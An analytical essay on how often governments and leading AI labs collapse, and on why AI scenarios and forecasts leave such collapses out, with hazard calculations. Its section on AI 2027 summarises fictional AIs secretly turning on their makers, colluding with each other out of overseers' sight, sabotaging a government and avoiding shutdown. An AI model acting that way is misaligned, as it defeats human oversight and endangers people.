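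On Saturday, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. They had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. On Sunday, Altman went to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the third chief executive in three days. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

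On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people had signed by the morning and more than 700 of roughly 770 by the evening. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board.

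By the definitions used for states, this was a leader exit that lasted less than five days, and the staff nearly turned it into a collapse. In their letter, the staff said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Unlike deposit insurance, which makes it safe for depositors to stay, that promise made it safe to leave. Signing was also a much smaller commitment than resigning, so employees could show how many of them were prepared to leave before anyone had to.

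The signatures do not show how many employees would have left. Business Insider later quoted employees who had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft, which looks like preference falsification in favour of the rebels. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since the share sale probably depended on his return.

Public prediction markets had little chance of giving a warning, because a handful of people planned Altman's dismissal in private. Traders on sites such as Manifold and Polymarket could bet on his return only after he had gone. From the news, his return looked likely on Saturday, unlikely on Sunday night and likely again on Monday. A statistical model would have done no better at predicting the dismissal, because OpenAI was growing quickly and its investors were about to value it at almost three times as much as they had early that year.

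### Labs that lost their people

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and released a model on 7 March 2024 that it described as close to OpenAI's best. Twelve days later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology, so the investors got their money back. The company still exists, but it no longer competes at the frontier. A forecasting question about whether Inflection would go bankrupt or be bought would have missed the collapse.

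Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, as did Google with Character.AI that August. In July 2025, OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, fell through. On Friday 11 July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and paid $2.4 billion for a licence. Cognition, a rival of Windsurf, bought the rest of the company the following Monday.

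By a rough count, eleven Western start-ups were building large models of their own in 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Mistral, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha. Together they spent about 28 company-years as independent labs up to the end of 2025, and hiring deals ended that independence for three of them. That is a rate of 11% a year, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 31%. The true uncertainty is larger, because all three deals came within six months of one another and had a common cause. Training costs were rising faster than smaller labs could raise money, and large companies probably expected regulators to delay or block full acquisitions.

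xAI's merger with SpaceX, in February 2026, kept the lab working under the same owner. By then about half of xAI's twelve founders had left, mostly one at a time. Murati's own start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, lost three founding members to OpenAI in a single week in January 2026. It carried on, so losing several founders at once does not always bring down a lab.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also cut off a lab's customers. Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

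On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

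After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Treasury removed Claude within a week, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried. The company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood.

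The California court suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August it ruled them unlawful, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its policy and had not given the company a fair hearing beforehand.

The government won a second case, which concerned a narrower exclusion under a different law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its supply chain (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had sometimes stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would work as needed in an operation. The Pentagon can therefore refuse Claude in its own systems and in contractors' work for it, but the much wider ban remains void unless a higher court revives it.

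On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the September decision stood.

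Unlike the firing at OpenAI, this attack came with public notice. Newspapers had covered the dispute since January, and Hegseth set a deadline. Anthropic survived, so a forecaster who concluded on 27 February that it was finished would have been wrong. On 19 November, its first day of trading, its shares closed 17% above their offer price while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

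### Borrowed money and falling shares

Those lows were part of a long fall in AI shares. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, The Next Web, November 2026). An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

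A fall in share prices makes a lab's next round of funding smaller or more expensive, but it does not reduce the cash the lab already has. The effect depends on how long that cash will last. A lab with $40 billion that spends $2 billion a month more than it earns can last 20 months without new money. If commitments to pay for data centres raise the shortfall to $5 billion a month, it can last eight. Outsiders can estimate these figures for a listed company from its quarterly accounts, so they should have months of warning before it runs out of cash, unless lenders or suppliers demand their money early.

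The labs' owners and suppliers do much of the borrowing. The Bank of England noted in July 2026 that free cash flow was falling at the biggest cloud companies, and that trouble repaying their debts could affect financing worldwide. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates the companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). That figure includes leases and guarantees as well as debt, and it is not a forecast of losses.

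The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says it makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in a lab that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Both companies look healthier while the money keeps flowing, and both suffer if it stops. This could lead to a common shock, in which one loss of confidence hurts several labs at once. But the Bank also found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited. Anthropic's record share sale, two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, shows that investors were still willing to finance at least one leading lab.

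### Published forecasts of a lab's failure

Well-known predictions that a leading lab will fail or lose its independence usually don't include a probability. In January 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby bet in *The New York Times* that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months, and thought a richer company might absorb it. A bet implies a probability above 50%, and the forecast can be scored at its July 2027 deadline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He did not say how likely that was or whether the labs would remain private companies.

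From 2023 to 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI division had about 12 lab-years between them, in which one leader left briefly and no lab collapsed. That record is compatible with a collapse rate anywhere from zero to about 22% a year. The 0.36% bankruptcy rate for listed companies is probably too low for loss-making labs, and the 11% rate for the start-ups is probably too high for the leaders, so a few per cent a year is a reasonable judgement for the leading labs.

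Losing a leader is much more likely. Roughly one in ten large American companies changes its chief executive in a typical year. At that rate, the chance that all three labs keep the same chief executives for five years is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Founders usually stay longer than hired managers, but even with a turnover rate of 5% a year, the chance is 46%.

### Would somebody rescue a lab?

A leading lab may be too valuable to be allowed to fail. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, and a government in a race with China might not let either lab disappear. Governments have often stepped in to limit the damage from corporate failures. The US government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank within two days of its closure, and it rescued the carmaker General Motors in 2009.

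Rescues are unreliable, however. The US central bank helped to save the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, which encouraged investors to expect the same for Lehman Brothers, but Lehman went bankrupt six months later. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might back the company's borrowing, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. He said America had at least five major frontier companies and "if one fails, others will take its place".

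The richest potential rescuers might be in trouble at the same time as the lab. The Bank of England counted $4 trillion in AI commitments from a group of companies that includes Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. If investors lost faith in AI as a whole, a lab would need help just as its backers were cutting their own spending. A rescue is much more likely if one lab fails for its own reasons, such as a scandal or a boardroom fight.

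Even a successful rescue can end a lab's independence. Silicon Valley Bank's customers kept their money, but its shareholders lost theirs and its chief executive lost his job. General Motors kept making cars, but the government pushed out its chief executive. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 would have saved the researchers' work but left OpenAI almost empty. Such a rescue may change little in a forecast of how fast AI improves, because the researchers and computers would still be at work. But it would count as a collapse in a forecast that depends on who controls the most capable models or on one lab's safety policy.

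## What AI scenarios and exercises assume about their actors

The rates so far are about 0.5% a year for the breakdown of a great power's regime and a few per cent a year for the collapse of a leading lab. Writers of AI scenarios rarely use numbers like these. To find out what they assume instead, a reader can check whether a government falls in each scenario, whether a lab fails or loses its independence, whether AI is the cause, and whether the event changes how the story ends.

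### Who falls in the published scenarios

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, almost month by month through 2027. A committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

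China's government falls in the slowdown ending. By 2028 China's most advanced AI has secretly turned against its makers and is negotiating with its American counterpart without their knowledge. It agrees to let the Americans replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of the resources in space. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, AI systems sabotage the party's attempts to suppress them, and a "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" leads to elections. The scenario does not explain why this happens in 2030 rather than a year earlier or later. The coup also changes little, because the two AIs had settled the balance of power two years before.

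The mechanism is plausible if AI ever becomes that capable. A government that relies on AI for repression would be as unsure of its machines as the Shah's government was of its soldiers.

In the race ending, both governments stay in office until the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. By the end of 2027 the AI could plausibly stage a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions instead.

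Labs fare worse than governments in AI 2027. In both endings, China starts merging its AI companies into one group around DeepCent in mid-2026 and finishes within a year. In the slowdown ending, the American president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's.

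Events in 2026 have tested some of these assumptions. In the story, the Chinese merger is under way by mid-2026, but Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu were still releasing separate models that November. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the American takeover works because the companies' leaders cooperate, accept nominal payments and do not sue. When the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic, the company sued, and a court suspended the measures within a month.

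American politics is calm by comparison. The president's term ends on schedule. The vice-president, who trailed badly in March 2028, wins the election easily in November, so policy barely changes. According to another footnote, AI is only second on the White House's list of priorities in February 2027 because first place goes to "whatever crisis is happening at the time". This crisis, which has no effect on the rest of the story, might be a war in the Middle East or "some domestic political upheaval".

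In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the American government to draw the leading labs into a national project. He warns that a group that controls superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could overthrow a government, but he treats this as a danger to prevent and does not include it in his main forecast.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", progress slows, a trade war pushes up costs and investors lose interest. In one ending, the leading company's enormous last attempt at a breakthrough disappoints, AI shares plunge and several start-ups fold, but the biggest firms survive. In the other, the attempt succeeds, and hackers later use a rival's freely available model to cripple businesses and local governments. No national government falls in either ending.

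| Scenario | Does a government fall? | Does a lab fail or lose its independence? | Cause | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Only when AI kills nearly everyone | Yes, Chinese labs merge | AI | The merger keeps China close behind |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes, China's, around 2030 | Yes, in both countries | AI | The American closures matter a lot, China's fall very little |
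| *Situational Awareness* | Only as a danger to prevent | Yes, labs join a government project | AI | Large, since the project is meant to keep America ahead |
| CFG, "Plateau" | No | Yes, start-ups fold in one ending | Slow AI progress and a weak economy | Small, since the biggest firms survive |

AI, or disappointment with AI, contributes to every collapse in the table. No president dies in office, no Chinese succession goes wrong, and no board dismisses the head of a leading lab, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The scenarios and exercises allow for political change, but almost only as a result of AI.

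Assuming that governments survive is a small error over short periods. If the American and Chinese regimes each have a 0.5% chance of breaking down per year, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 5%, so a writer who assumes both survive is very probably right. The error is larger for labs. If three leading labs each have a 3% chance of collapsing per year, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 37%.

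### What happens when people play the actors

Players in a role-playing exercise, unlike characters in a written scenario, can do things its designers did not think of. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published account of such an exercise. It covers 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked on AI or were training to.

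Four teams of players represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams don't know what the others have chosen when they make their choices, and they can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then works out all the results at the same time, using each team's budget and its scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice usually decides whether that AI is safe.

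The players produced a good deal of instability between countries. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader, and in a few, somebody used nuclear weapons. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one of them usually cheated. Governments often tried to take over companies or partner with them towards the end of a game.

The rules also allow for some resistance inside a country. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require the team to pass an "internal stability check", which represents opposition in Congress. Facilitators usually let the Chinese team nationalise companies without one. This reflects a real difference between the two systems, but it also builds in the assumption that the Chinese government can do what it wants at home.

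A company can therefore lose its independence, but the rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe include no check on whether a government survives or a company runs out of money. Players can write almost any action, so someone could attempt a coup, but a government is unlikely to fall unless a player or the facilitator thinks of it.

We can estimate how much this leaves out by assuming that each game covers about ten years. If each of the two governments had a 0.5% chance of regime breakdown a year, at least one would break down in about 10% of games, or roughly four of the 43. If each of the two companies had a 3% chance of collapse a year, at least one would collapse in about 46% of games, or roughly 20 of the 43.

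Exercises have a practical reason to leave out sudden collapses, since a team that lost its government in the second turn would have little to do for the rest of the day. A facilitator could let that team continue as the new government, which would test whether an agreement survives a change of regime.

The paper's findings come from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the games, so their accounts of the others rely on memory and a few client reports. They also decided how the players' actions turned out. The results are good evidence of what informed people try to do in an AI race, but weak evidence of how often any given outcome would occur.

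The actors are even more stable in an exercise from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, which is about a "robot insurgency". The players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. They work out what the crisis means, discuss options prepared by their staffs and recommend a response. This is a sensible way to find out what such a committee would do, but it assumes that the committee always meets and that the president is always there to receive its advice.

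About 25 exercises of this kind informed *AI 2027*. One later version gave players an American government much more competent and more worried about AI than people expect the real one to be. That assumption suits a test of what good leadership could achieve, but it settled one of the largest political uncertainties before the game began.

### Reasons to keep the actors fixed

Scenario writers have good reasons to keep the same actors throughout. If each of two governments and three labs can either survive or collapse, there are 32 possible combinations, which is more versions of a story than anyone would read. Fixed actors also make AI's effects easier to see. If the Chinese government fell halfway through for unrelated reasons, readers could not tell how much of the ending was due to AI.

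There is also no good basis for choosing a date. A constant risk of 0.5% a year gives no reason to prefer 2028 to 2029, so any date would be as arbitrary as the one Bernard Levin picked for the Soviet collapse. A date can also look like a threat or a wish. Writers who want the United States and China to make an agreement have little to gain from predicting when one of the two governments will fall. The passages on revolution in *AI 2027* were sensitive enough that Chinese-language reports omitted them.

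Planners can still prepare for a collapse without predicting its date. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, published *China after Communism* (2025), edited by Miles Yu, on how to prepare for a China without the Communist Party. Planners rarely combine this kind of work with planning for AI.

Another defence is that scenarios are tools for testing plans and do not need to be probable. CFG takes this view of its scenarios, which explore how different assumptions create different problems for policymakers and do not predict a single outcome. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, similarly argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better.

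This is a good argument for writing scenarios but a weak one for assuming the actors stay in place, because an engineer also wants to know what happens if a support gives way. CFG's scenarios vary mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. A policymaker who tests a plan against them will learn a lot about AI, but much less about whether the plan would survive a change of regime.

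### A plan that needs two governments

The problem is sharpest in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely.

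The plan therefore needs cooperation between Washington and Beijing for more than a decade. If each country has a 0.5% chance of regime breakdown per year, the chance that at least one breaks down between mid-2026 and mid-2040 is about 13%. Changes of leader are much more likely. The American constitution guarantees at least two new presidents by 2037, and Xi Jinping would be 87 in 2040. A new leader might keep the agreement, but the plan needs to address what would make that likely.

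Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally. This is a fair way to test whether the best available policy would work. If the plan fails even with an ideal American government, it will fail with a real one. But success under those conditions shows only that the plan could work, not how well it would work under a government that is divided, distracted or new.

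In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". He points out that two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who gets the benefits. An agreement lasts only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

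A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed another gap, that the American government never takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks candidates might compete to offer voters the most drastic solution, and that a takeover would beat any milder proposal. If that happened, the agreement would still have two governments behind it, but not the private companies the plan is built around.

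Any plan has to assume something about the governments involved, because a plan for every possible government would be useless. But planners could still say which parts would survive a collapse. For example, monitoring equipment already installed in data centres might remain after the government that agreed to it falls, while a promise between two leaders might lapse once either of them is gone.

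### How a likely story leaves out likely surprises

The defence that scenarios need not be probable is less useful for *AI 2027*, because its authors state that their goal is "predictive accuracy". According to an earlier note in the scenario, they wrote it by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. This method leaves out rare events even when at least one of them is likely to happen.

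Suppose a writer works in steps of three months, and each step has a 5% chance of a major upset, such as the death of a leader, the failure of a lab or a coup. "No upset" is the best guess at every step, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome produces a story with no upsets. But over 20 steps, or five years, the chance of at least one upset is 64%, so the story is probably wrong to leave them out.

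Readers may also find a detailed story more convincing than it should be. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

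A scenario that gives a date for every new model can seem more convincing than a statement that something unexpected will probably happen. Because the governments and companies still exist at the end, readers may think the authors examined their stability and found it solid, when in most cases the authors assumed it.

*AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures and notes that its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026. It estimates that AI progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story, but gives no comparable range for whether its governments and companies survive.

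### Shell's Soviet scenarios

In the early 1980s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios about a political break in the Soviet Union. Peter Schwartz, who led the team, describes them in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Shell's best-known success with scenarios came earlier, in the 1973 oil crisis, when planning helped it cope better than its competitors.

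Shell was deciding whether to develop Troll, a huge and very expensive gas field off Norway. The field's profits depended partly on competition from cheap Soviet gas. European governments had informally limited the Soviet share of their market to about 35% for political reasons, but if the Cold War eased, they might drop the limit and prices could fall. Shell's planners therefore only needed to know whether the Soviet Union could change enough to affect this one investment.

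In 1983, Shell's scenario planners presented two scenarios. In "Incrementalism", the Soviet Union carried on much as before. In "The Greening of Russia", economic failure and a shrinking supply of workers forced it to restructure and open up to the West. Schwartz writes that the planners suggested watching for the rise of a little-known official, Mikhail Gorbachev, as a sign that the pressures for change were winning. Gorbachev became leader in March 1985.

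This was a good forecast of reform, and Schwartz recalls that many Soviet specialists had dismissed the idea. But the planners only expected the Soviet Union to change its policies. They did not describe its collapse, in which the Communist Party lost power and the country split into 15 states.

The evidence for their success also has familiar weaknesses. Schwartz published his account after the reforms had happened, and nobody has a full list of Shell's scenarios about political change to compare it with. Shell gave neither scenario a probability, so neither can be scored as a forecast.

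Even so, the planners showed that a scenario of a political break can be useful without a date. They wrote a scenario in which an important actor changed, worked out what that would mean for a decision and named an early sign that it was happening. Shell went ahead with Troll, which began producing gas in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

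## How to include sudden political events in an AI forecast

Shell's planners did not put a probability on a political break, but a forecaster can do so in four steps: giving each actor a yearly chance of collapse, allowing for events that could hit several actors at once, choosing the period, and estimating how much each collapse would change the course of AI. The chances of collapse below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own and redo the arithmetic in a few minutes.

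### A yearly chance for each actor

Suppose a scenario has seven actors, the American and Chinese states and five labs, and that each year each state has a 1% chance of regime breakdown and each lab a 5% chance of collapse. The 1% is twice the rate of breakdown among great powers that weren't losing a war, to allow for the possibility that AI makes takeovers easier. The 5% is above the few per cent that seems reasonable for the leading labs, because a list of five will include some weaker companies, but below the 11% for the start-ups of 2023.

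The table assumes that the seven are independent. The last column uses lower hazards, 0.5% for each state and 3% for each lab.

| Actors | All survive one year | All survive five years | Five years, lower hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| Five labs | 77% | 28% | 47% |
| All seven | 76% | 25% | 44% |

The chance that all seven actors survive five years is only 25%, and nearly all of the risk comes from the labs. Even with the lower hazards, at least one actor is more likely than not to collapse. Still, the most likely of the 128 possible combinations is that nobody collapses. The next most likely, in which one particular lab fails and everyone else survives, has a chance of about 7%.

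The hazard can also vary from year to year. China's Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027, and a forecaster who worries about the succession might give the Chinese state a 3% chance of breakdown that year and 0.7% in each of the next four. The five-year chance is then 5.7%, compared with 4.9% at a constant 1% a year.

It is safer to estimate a lab's hazard by starting from the base rate and dividing it among the ways the lab could fail than by combining a separate estimate for each one. Otherwise the total depends on how many ways are listed. Ten ways at 2% a year each come to 18%, which is higher than the rate for the start-ups, even though each 2% estimate seems cautious.

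### Shocks that hit several actors

The weakest assumption in the table is that the labs collapse independently. The leading labs depend on the same few chipmakers and many of the same investors, and the US government could take over all the American ones in a day. Suppose a shock that brings down all five labs, such as a funding freeze or a war that cuts off the supply of chips, has a 3% chance of happening each year. Each lab also has a 2% chance per year of collapsing for its own reasons. A lab's total hazard is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.9%, almost the same as before.

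In a milder version, the shock is twice as likely, at 6% a year, but each lab has a 50% chance of surviving it. Each lab's hazard is again 4.9%. The next table compares the three cases over one year.

| Labs that collapse | Independent | Shock brings down all five | Labs have even odds in a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 87.7% | 85.1% |
| One | 20.4% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Two to four | 2.3% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
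| All five | 0.00003% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

All three columns average about one collapse every four years, but a shared shock concentrates the collapses in fewer years. With the severe shock, the chance that at least one lab fails in a given year is 12%, compared with 23% if labs fail independently, while the chance that all five fail in the same year rises from about one in three million to 3%. Over five years, the chance of losing all five is 14%, compared with 0.06% if failures are independent.

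Data on single companies cannot show which column is right, because a lab's own hazard is the same in all of them. A forecaster can learn more from whether past failures came in clusters, as the great-power breakdowns around the two world wars and the hiring deals of 2024 did. The severity of the shock is still a guess, so a forecaster should try more than one value. Switching from the severe shock to the milder one lowers the chance of losing all five labs from 3% to 0.2%.

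Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect even if the labs are independent. Suppose all five labs have the same hazard, which is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that all five survive five years is 36%, compared with 28% if the hazard is known to be 5%. If they all survive, the forecaster should be 83% sure that the hazard was 2% and lower the estimated hazard for the next five years.

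### How far away the AI milestone is

Sudden political events matter more to a forecast the later very capable AI arrives. If each of the two states has a 1% chance of breaking down per year, the chance that at least one does is 2% over one year and 39% over 25. Current forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive cover almost the whole range from one to 25 years.

The AI Futures Project is at the short end of the range of AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that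 Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. In August, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November.

The long end of the range comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The panellists forecast when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as human labour. Both experts and superforecasters typically gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

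| Forecast | Year | At least one state breaks down first | All five labs last until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2% | 77% |
| Experts' 25% point for AGI | 2039 | 23% | 4% |
| Superforecasters' median for AGI | 2047 | 34% | 0.5% |
| Experts' median for AGI | 2050 | 38% | 0.2% |
| Experts' 75% point for AGI | 2065 | 54% | Below 0.1% |

The last two columns start at the end of 2026, use the 1% and 5% hazards, and treat the actors as independent. If the AI Futures Project is right, a forecast can assume with little error that both states last until the milestone, though the possible collapse of a lab already needs some attention. If the panel is right, a forecast that assumes both regimes last ignores a large risk, and one that assumes all five labs last is almost certainly wrong.

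The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of twenty years. Newer evidence favours the shorter dates. The median expert on the panel forecast that by the end of 2026, AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

Politics still matters on a short timeline because the hazard may rise after the milestone. The AI-enabled coups that Forethought describes need AI that surpasses top human experts. A scenario that runs from 2027 to 2035 would then have one year of low hazard followed by several years in which the hazard is higher and very uncertain.

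### What the timeline models leave out

The models behind the short forecasts describe the speed of research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain three ways to anchor their main model: the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs, and revenue. The November update combined that model with five simpler methods, all of which extrapolate AI progress. Their central dates for the superhuman researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028.

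None of the six methods has a term for a war, a change of regime or the failure of the leading lab. The forecast is conditional on one political assumption, that there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that it covers only the dynamics the project considers most important, and that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses.

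Other forecasters have used their judgement to account for politics. The original timelines forecast for *AI 2027* had an "all things considered" version, in which the forecasters adjusted the models' results for geopolitics and the economy. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* gave later dates than the scenario, partly because the forecasting company expected "likely government intervention". Making these adjustments is better than making none, but a single overall adjustment combines the effects of events as different as a war, a new law and a bankruptcy, so if the forecast turns out wrong, nobody can tell which of them the forecaster misjudged.

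### What a collapse does to research

The fourth step is to estimate the effect. A forecaster divides the future into branches that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility, and then adds them up:

P(milestone) = sum of P(branch) × P(milestone | branch)

The last term is the chance of reaching the milestone if that branch happens. To estimate it, a forecaster needs to know how much research survives the collapse of the organisation or state that funded it.

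Soviet science is the best-studied case. Russia's spending on research and development fell from about 2% of GDP in 1990 to about 0.7% in 1992, while GDP itself was shrinking. The number of people working in research fell from 1.9 million in 1990 to about 0.9 million in 2000. This damage lasted much longer than the political crisis, which ended within months.

Small grants preserved some of the scientific capacity that would otherwise have been lost. Soon after the Soviet Union ended, the financier George Soros gave grants of about $500 to more than 28,000 scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), by the economist Ina Ganguli, compares scientists just above the cutoff for a grant with those just below it. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science.

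Other scientists took their knowledge abroad. In an earlier paper, *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, Americans cited their Soviet-era papers more often than comparable papers. But George Borjas and Kirk Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), found that American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped with those of the Soviet arrivals became less productive. Many moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet arrivals' work roughly made up for this loss, so total mathematical output hardly grew.

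This is probably because university posts and space in good journals did not grow with the number of mathematicians. For AI labs, the scarce resource is computing power. If a lab fails and its researchers join rivals without bringing its chips, they will compete with the rivals' staff for computing power, and total progress may not increase much.

Computing power can also move between labs, sometimes faster than staff can. Labs rent much of it, and a data centre keeps working when its tenant leaves. In March 2025, Semafor reported that Microsoft had passed up an option on about $12 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and that OpenAI had taken it instead. A state's breakdown disrupts computing power more than a lab's collapse does, because chips are of little use without reliable electricity and paid staff.

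A rough calculation shows how much the collapse of one lab could delay a milestone. Suppose the lab does 20% of all frontier research, the milestone is 24 months away, and progress is proportional to total effort. The lab collapses, and over the next six months rivals gradually absorb 70% of its people and chips. Total effort drops to 80% of its original level at first, then recovers to 94%. The milestone arrives after 26 months, a delay of two months.

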